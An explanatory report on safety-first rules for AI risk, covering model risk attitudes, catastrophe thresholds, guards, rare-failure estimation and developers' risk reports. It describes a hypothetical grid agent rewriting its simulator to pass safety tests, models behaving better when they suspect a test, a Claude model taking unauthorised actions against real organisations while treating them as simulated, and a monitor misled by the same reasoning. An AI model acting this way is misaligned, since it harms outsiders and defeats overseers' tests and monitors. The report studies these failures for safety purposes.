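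Dhoot and colleagues trained two Gemma models that nearly matched the copies that could see the constitution, and two Qwen models that improved much less on the standard questions. When the researchers changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task, the best Qwen versions made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models that had trained on the standard questions.

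There were also unwanted effects. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point where the target agent would be indifferent. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This could be a problem in a system meant to avoid catastrophe, because it might give too little weight to dangers that develop slowly.

### How current models handle risk

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the risk attitudes of nine models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, without training them to be cautious. They offered each model a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with equal chances of a larger and a smaller prize, and varied the sure sum to find where the model switched. In one series, the smaller prize was half the gamble's average payout and the larger prize was one and a half times the average. The table shows how much of the average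 payout the models would give up for certainty. The last row shows Forethought's target, calculated for comparison.

| Model | Average payout of $10 | Average payout of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | under 4% either way | under 4% either way |
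| CARA with α = 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

The four models in the first three rows became more cautious as the stakes rose, but none came close to the target at $10 million. Sonnet 5's answer at that stake roughly matches a CRRA function with a γ of 2, which is within the range Toda considers typical of people.

The researchers also had models choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. Switching from the gamble to the sure sum at about 9.5 tokens counts as risk-neutral, because the sure sums were whole numbers. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value. Anthropic's recent models are exceptions. Claude Opus 5 is more cautious and its answers vary more, and Opus 5.5 often refuses to choose.

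Five of the nine models were more cautious for a human than for at least one other recipient. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 tokens when playing for itself and at 7.8 when playing for a person. Opus 5 switched at 9.1 for itself, 8.0 for a person and 9.5 for another AI. GPT-5.6 made no distinction.

The result most relevant to safety-first rules came from realistic stories. In some, the worse outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models that were cautious in these stories hardly changed their answers when the researchers reworded the question. They were much less consistent when the worse outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue, and they had to judge how much that mattered. The researchers' tentative explanation is that a stated threshold gives a model one clear rule to follow. If so, some models already apply something like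 a safety-first rule when a prompt specifies where the disaster begins.

Training affects a model's attitude to risk even when caution is not its purpose. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) distinguishes how strongly a model reacts to rising danger from how cautious it is in general. A safety-first system needs both qualities, because a model that is equally cautious about every option cannot identify the one least likely to end in disaster.

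None of this shows how a model would treat a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, and they caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what an AI does when acting on its own.

### When the designers draw the threshold in the wrong place

An AI that minimises the chance of harm to people needs a definition of harm, and its designers may get the definition wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an AI that knows its environment well and pursues a fixed but imperfect objective. The objective scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

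One definition treats an AI system's performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the results of two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes, so it falls over and does nothing useful or harmful. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world into something nobody wants.

To stay above that threshold, the objective must contain enough information about what the designers really want. In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, v the lowest acceptable chance of a safe result, and a the chance that the AI could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. The objective must then contain at least

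(1/a) × [v × log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information. The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because they are harder to pick out. The factor 1/a is there because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designers have to identify many alternatives.

Suppose that v is 50% and that s and a are both one in a million. The bracket is then about 9 bits, and the objective needs at least 9 million bits. That is about a megabyte, far less than the data developers already use, so the theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are far rarer or harder to attain than this. Marklund and colleagues believe they are. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and has to minimise power cuts and pass simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the settings that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that it still passes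 the tests. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

The weakest assumption is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A system that has learned not to burn down hospitals has presumably also learned something about whether to burn down schools. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that have the same value, but their AI still cannot learn about one group from another. They also suggest letting the AI keep learning what people want as it works, which their theorem does not cover.

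Limiting the AI's capability helps because it leaves the AI less able to exploit mistakes in its objective. In their model, a limited AI starts from a set of harmless but uninformed policies and chooses each one with a probability proportional to

e^(λ × score)

where the score comes from the imperfect objective and λ measures how hard the AI optimises. If λ is zero, the AI does nothing useful. If λ is very large, it finds whatever scores best, including outcomes that the designers scored wrongly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designers can convey, some objective and some value of λ do better than the harmless starting point, provided that some of the starting policies are better than others. The proof does not show how to find that λ, and in practice developers would have to discover when they were approaching the danger point without passing it.

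Replacing a detailed objective with a catastrophe threshold does not escape the theorem, since its simplest version already has only safe and unsafe outcomes. But a threshold may tolerate more mistakes. In one model from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), an objective is catastrophic if enough optimisation is bound to lead to the worst state. If people consider no state perfect, a single error can make an objective catastrophic, because the AI may give the worst state, such as a train crash, the highest score. But if people consider 90 of 100 states equally perfect, the objective must be wrong about at least 90 states before the worst one is inevitable, because with fewer errors at least one of those 90 still has a top score and the AI might choose it.

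That protection is weak, because the AI might also choose the crash. Suppose the designers mistakenly label the crash as safe. If the AI can cause a crash with 99.9% certainty but can complete a safe journey with only 99% certainty, a safety-first rule selects the crash. The tolerance for error also shrinks as the share of acceptable states falls, so it almost disappears if safe outcomes are as rare as Marklund and colleagues suppose.

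An AI that tries to make the probability of catastrophe as low as possible can be dangerous even if the threshold is correct. There is always some further precaution to take, and controlling people might be an effective one. Requiring the AI only to keep the probability below a cap removes this motive once the risk is below the cap.

### Caps, prohibitions and guards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score. To limit the probability of catastrophe, developers also record whether each trial ended in one, and the training program subtracts a penalty L from the score if it did. The program raises L if catastrophes are more frequent than the limit allows and lowers L if they are less frequent. It then updates the system and repeats the process. This procedure searches for the right value of Arzac's fixed penalty.

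A system that learns under a cap on risk can exploit it by choosing at random. Under the 3% cap in the launch example, delaying is the best single option, with an expected value of 88.2. But if the system launches now with a one-in-three chance and otherwise delays, the total risk is exactly 3% and the expected value rises to about 90.5. The system then satisfies the cap on average but sometimes takes an action that exceeds it. To prevent this, developers have to apply the cap to each action separately. Developers also have to run the trials in simulation, because they cannot let the system learn from real catastrophes.

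Several methods for language models limit the severity of bad results without capping the chance of a catastrophe. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training that uses expected shortfall and raised the average score on the prompts where models tend to do worst. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by letting the user choose how much weight the model gives to the worst results, without retraining it.

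Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantilizer limits how hard a system optimises. It starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the chance of catastrophe can also rise by at most a factor of 1/q.

Suppose human developers in the launch example would launch now 10% of the time, delay 30% of the time and never launch 60% of the time, for an overall risk of 1.1%. A quantilizer that keeps the top fifth of these choices would launch now half the time and delay half the time. Its risk would be 3.5%, below the guaranteed ceiling of 5.5%, which is five times the developers' risk. The guarantee doesn't require a definition of catastrophe, so it is attractive when designers distrust their own threshold. But it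 is useful only if the human actions are already very safe, and it weakens each time the system makes another choice.

Other designs restrict the actions that a system may take. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes prohibitions, for example on killing, that no benefit can outweigh. One argument is that if an AI concludes it should kill millions of people, it is much more likely to be misaligned than correct. A prohibition could also stop an AI from interfering with its off switch, even if it would prefer to stay on.

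Almost every action carries some risk of killing someone, so a literal ban on risking death would forbid driving to a shop. Barrington proposes calculating the expected harm and rounding it. Suppose each death counts as 1 and the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1. A one-in-a-million risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so the AI may weigh the benefits as usual. The same risk to a million people has an expected harm of 1, which does not round to zero. A rule that ignored all one-in-a-million risks would treat the two cases alike.

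Rounding has the same kind of inconsistency as a probability cap. In Barrington's example, someone aims a 100-chamber revolver holding one bullet at a woman. If the bullet is in the first chamber, firing would kill her but prevent many other deaths. If it is elsewhere, firing would only frighten her. The shooter has a duty not to kill but none to save lives, so he should not fire in either case. Yet if he does not know where the bullet is, his 1% chance of killing her rounds to zero, and the lives he might save make firing the better choice. Barrington accepts the inconsistency and argues that it would not make an AI behave irrationally. He also notes that an AI could split one forbidden risk into many small permitted ones, and suggests stricter rounding for an AI that has already taken some risk.

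A prohibition can also have loopholes. An AI forbidden to kill might make people's lives so miserable that they kill themselves. Marklund and colleagues' theorem does not apply to rules that judge actions directly, but an AI following a ban on killing still has to predict what its actions will cause.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would leave that prediction to a separate system. An agent proposes an action, and a guard with no goals of its own estimates the probability that the action will cause harm. If the estimate is above a fixed limit, the guard blocks the action. A cautious version estimates the probability under several theories of how the world works and uses the highest estimate from the theories that the evidence has not ruled out.

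Suppose the guard assigns 90% probability to a theory on which the chance of harm is 0.01%, 9% to one on which it is 0.1%, and 1% to one on which it is 20%. The average estimate is about 0.2%, so a 1% limit on the average would allow the action. The cautious guard would block the action if it still considered the third theory plausible. This caution blocks some harmless actions, but it provides protection when an unlikely theory turns out to be true.

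The guard depends on accurate estimates of harm, and a capable agent could learn to propose actions whose danger the guard underestimates. The guard also needs a safe alternative when it blocks everything the agent proposes. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a system that runs an electricity grid may cause a blackout by doing nothing.

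## Estimating small probabilities and enforcing a limit

A safety-first rule takes the probability of disaster as given, so somebody has to estimate it, whether a company applies the rule to a launch or a guard applies it to an AI system's next action. A developer or regulator who wants to keep that probability below 1% has to define the disaster, specify which systems and what period the limit covers, and justify the 1% figure. They then need an estimate to compare with the limit, and the power to stop the deployment if the estimate is too high.

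No existential catastrophe has happened yet, however a developer defines it, so developers cannot estimate its probability from past frequency. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace several routes to extinction but decline to estimate its probability. Developers instead measure how often smaller failures occur, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, and argue from those rates to the risk of catastrophe. Even for these smaller failures, it takes a great deal of testing to show that the rate is low.

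### How many tests a low failure rate requires

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the developer needs enough tasks that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

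| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The test also rejects many safe models. A model that fails once in 100,000 tasks is ten times safer than the limit of 1 in 10,000, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

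The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the 30,000 tasks are really 300 situations, each reworded 100 times, and the model reacts the same way to every rewording, the tasks provide no more evidence than 300 would. A clean record then rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 100.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that the tests miss the dangerous situations altogether, and that the model would then fail in 1% of real tasks. That possibility alone contributes a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when a calculation produces a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation rests on a mistake may be much larger.

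This problem is especially serious for AI because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that the situations a capable system might face are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Errors matter more when a developer uses the estimates to choose between options. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a true 1% risk of disaster, and each estimate has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 0.35%. If the company's limit is 0.5%, there is an 82% chance that at least one version will appear to meet it, although all ten carry twice the permitted risk. A company that keeps retraining and retesting one model until it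 passes has the same problem.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It also misleads people who maximise expected utility, but a safety-first decision-maker is more exposed to it because the choice depends entirely on the probability of disaster, which is often the hardest number to estimate.

One remedy is to move each estimate towards the usual risk of similar systems, and to move it further if there has been little testing. Suppose similar systems usually have a 1% risk. The developer estimates a 0.3% risk for version A after thorough testing, and a 0.1% risk for version B from a few quick tests. On a logarithmic scale, the developer might accept 90% of A's estimated reduction from the usual risk but only 30% of B's. The adjusted estimates are 0.34% for A and 0.50% for B, so A is now the safer choice.

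Nobody knows the usual risk for a new kind of system, but the developer can still retest the chosen version on tasks it didn't use for training or selection. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught their models to do well on the published alignment tests.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

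Developers often look for rare failures with a red team, which searches for inputs that make the model behave dangerously. They then train the model until it handles those inputs safely. If the red team finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the dangerous inputs may be very rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without first finding an input that causes one.

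Their example is an engineering assistant M that receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A second program, C, gives 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1)

for descriptions drawn from a specified distribution. Suppose C gives 1 only when 20 features of the model's internal activity are all present, and each is present for 1% of descriptions. If the features are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No amount of random testing could have measured a probability that small.

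The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the features occur independently. If one unusual kind of request makes all 20 features appear together, and one in a million requests is of that kind, the chance of a catastrophe is at least one in a million. The estimate would then be too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴.

To apply the idea to a whole network, the researchers follow the distribution of its activity from layer to layer. Their simplest method approximates the activity in one layer by a normal distribution, calculates the mean and covariance this implies for the next layer, and continues until it reaches C's output. Normal approximations can be badly wrong about rare events, just as Roy's ratio is badly wrong about an investment that usually pays well but occasionally loses everything. A second method describes the activity as a sum of independent features. But a feature related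 to lethality might matter only in catastrophes, and a method fitted to the model's typical behaviour could easily leave it out.

Estimating small probabilities could be most useful against a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and behave harmfully, perhaps too rarely for a red team to notice. A harmless model would be far less likely to produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. The estimate would only have to be accurate enough to distinguish the two models.

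*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compared the Alignment Research Center's approach with importance sampling, a standard method that tests suspicious inputs more often and then gives each one less weight to compensate. The comparison used small models and outputs with probabilities as low as about one in a billion. Both approaches did better than random testing, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

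Other researchers extrapolate from the worst results they have seen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues found that the highest chance of a harmful answer among a set of queries rises predictably with the number of queries. They could forecast some failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their method assumes later queries resemble the tested ones. The Alignment Research Center's method needs a program that recognises catastrophic actions, and the center's researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build one.

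### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aircraft manufacturers aim to keep the probability of each catastrophic system failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. Testing alone cannot confirm this, because it would require three billion failure-free hours, which would take one aircraft more than 300,000 years. Manufacturers instead combine the measured failure rates of components with an analysis of how the components could fail together. Aviation rules also forbid designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

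Regulators derived the figure from past accidents. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. To keep new designs from doing worse, regulators limited the combined rate of all system failures to one per 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. AI developers who want to limit their total risk would also have to divide it among their deployments, because the risks add up.

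Software is an exception, because manufacturers do not have to calculate the probability of a programming error. The industry standard, DO-178C, instead specifies how thoroughly they must design, review and test a program, depending on how bad its failure would be. Aviation therefore has no precedent for showing that a complex program has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic error, as an equivalent limit for AI would require.

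The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to a reactor's core. When an owner wants to modify a plant, the commission looks at both the added risk and the total. It does not normally consider a change that adds more than one in 100,000 a year. If the change adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, the total must be below the benchmark. A similar rule for AI would limit the risk that a launch adds even when the background risk is already high. Nuclear plants must also have several layers of protection, whatever the calculated probability.

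Past accidents provide a rough check on nuclear estimates. The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five suffered severe core damage in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American benchmark, though the reactors differed in design and regulation. Estimates for advanced AI can't be checked this way because it has no comparable record.

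### What the rules for AI require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models must define levels of risk based mainly on what a model can do. The definitions may include probabilities but do not have to. Signatories must also estimate the risks, but they can do so in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

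The companies' own frameworks are similar. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 prohibited requests in a test, but it does not convert this limit into a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic combines capability levels with periodic reports that judge the overall risk in words.

| Rules | What they limit | Limit on the probability of disaster |
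|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Each catastrophic system failure | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor's core | One in 10,000 per reactor-year, as a benchmark |
| EU code of practice | Risk levels based mainly on capability | None |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Capability levels | None |
| xAI | Failure rates in tests | None |
| Anthropic | Capability levels and a verbal judgement of risk | None |

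The rules also differ in who can enforce them. Airlines cannot carry passengers in an aircraft that regulators have not certified, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but the developer usually decides whether to release it in the first place.

A developer can also relax its own rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

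### Judging risk in words

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the danger into several kinds of misalignment. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying these factors gives an expected loss, but a safety-first rule requires the probability of disaster.

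Anthropic expresses the factors in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so readers can't multiply them without choosing their own numbers. If one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 20%, three unlikely conditions have a combined probability of about 0.01% for the first reader and 0.8% for the second. They could accept every claim in the report and still disagree by a factor of 64. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the separate claims pointed to a "very low" risk, and that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain.

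METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

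That doubt limits how informative the rating is. Suppose an assessor rates 95% of low-risk models and 80% of high-risk models as "low". Someone who initially thought a model had a 20% chance of being high-risk should still put that chance at about 17% after the assessor rates it "low".

METR has found similar weaknesses in Anthropic's assessment of the risk from automated research, in which AI systems speed up the development of more powerful ones. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its "very low" rating, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but METR thought it plausible that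 those models had already crossed the company's early-warning level.

Outsiders have limited means of checking either judgement. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

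Anthropic also reworded its capability levels for automated research and biological weapons in the August report. Mowshowitz expects that any leading company whose model crosses such a level in a way that seems harmless will change the definition or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a level. He would prefer them to keep to the original wording, because a company in a hurry to release a model can easily convince itself that an exception is justified.

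A company can also hold back without estimating a probability. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

### A simulation that was real

A developer can collect a lot of data and still be wrong about what the data measure. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. These involved six runs in total, four of them in one incident. If the runs were independent trials, six failures would put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

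The UK AI Security Institute found a much higher rate when it tested one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of them (21%), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. That rate is about 5,000 times the one in Anthropic's data, though the two are not directly comparable because the institute was testing a single model and counted a wider range of actions. Even so, a developer who used Anthropic's rate to predict the model's behaviour in the institute's tests would have badly underestimated the risk.

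In Anthropic's own tests, a configuration error connected the models to the internet. Staff believed that the models had no internet access, in which case even a reckless model could not have harmed outsiders. Any estimate of harm that assumed the test environment was isolated was therefore worthless, however carefully staff had measured the models' behaviour.

The testers had also told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models often repeated this in their written reasoning. In July, Anthropic largely believed these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It revised that view in September, after editing the record of Mythos 5's run and restarting the model from different points. Stronger signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when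 it stopped. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

The first search had also missed some of the runs with internet access, including one with a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. None had combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When the company built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% rate implies for real situations.

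The Mythos 5 incident also shows the danger of multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads a model's reasoning afterwards, and it would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Suppose a model acts dangerously in 1 in 1,000 runs and the monitor misses 1% of bad behaviour overall. Multiplying these gives an undetected failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but if the same faulty reasoning causes the behaviour and misleads the monitor, the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. Other safeguards would have helped, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably blocked this kind of behaviour.

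### False precision and vague promises

Critics of numerical limits can object that a stated 0.3% chance of catastrophe looks like a measurement even if the people who produced it were mostly guessing. Navaie regards aviation's one-in-a-billion limit as a useful analogy but not as a target for AI alignment, because alignment has no accident statistics or well-defined ways of failing, and the systems keep changing. He would instead require stronger evidence for a safety claim when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse.

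*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) defends the use of numerical probabilities by American government agencies. Phillips-Robins cites the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who think it misleading to attach probabilities to events such as nuclear annihilation. He replies that officials have to decide anyway. Someone who approves a dangerous project has treated its risk as small enough to accept, whether or not they have written down a probability. He recommends that agencies publish numerical estimates with a full explanation in words, because calculations involving tiny probabilities and enormous losses are unreliable on their own. He also warns against ignoring a risk just because its estimated probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off, a danger of any probability limit.

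Nobody can show a vague claim to be wrong, which is a different defect. Cotra argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general for an outside evaluator to verify or disprove. She thinks companies and evaluators immediately need to produce and publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Admitting uncertainty does not replace that evidence. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent check of its main claim.

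The objection about false precision is strongest against a single figure for existential catastrophe. A range avoids much of the problem because it makes the uncertainty explicit, and it can still be compared with a limit. If a company's experts put the risk of a launch between 0.1% and 5%, the company has not met a 1% limit. Applying the limit to the top of the range also gives the company a reason to gather better evidence, since ignorance would no longer make a release easier.

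Companies could also publish probabilities for less extreme events that happen often enough to check. Suppose a developer lists 20 independent ways in which its safeguards might fail over the next six months and gives each a 5% chance. If six happen, either its estimates were too low or it was unlucky, since the chance of six or more would be about one in 3,000. If it had instead called each failure "unlikely", it could claim that it had never ruled any of them out.

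Regulators would have to choose limits that developers could realistically show they had met. If there is a 2% chance that the tests miss something important, no number of successful tests could show that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a billion. A regulator who insisted on that limit would have to forbid every advanced system or ignore the rule. A limit of 1% would be far weaker than anything aviation accepts. It would be easier to enforce if the regulator also set strict limits on failures that evaluators can count, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to outside systems.
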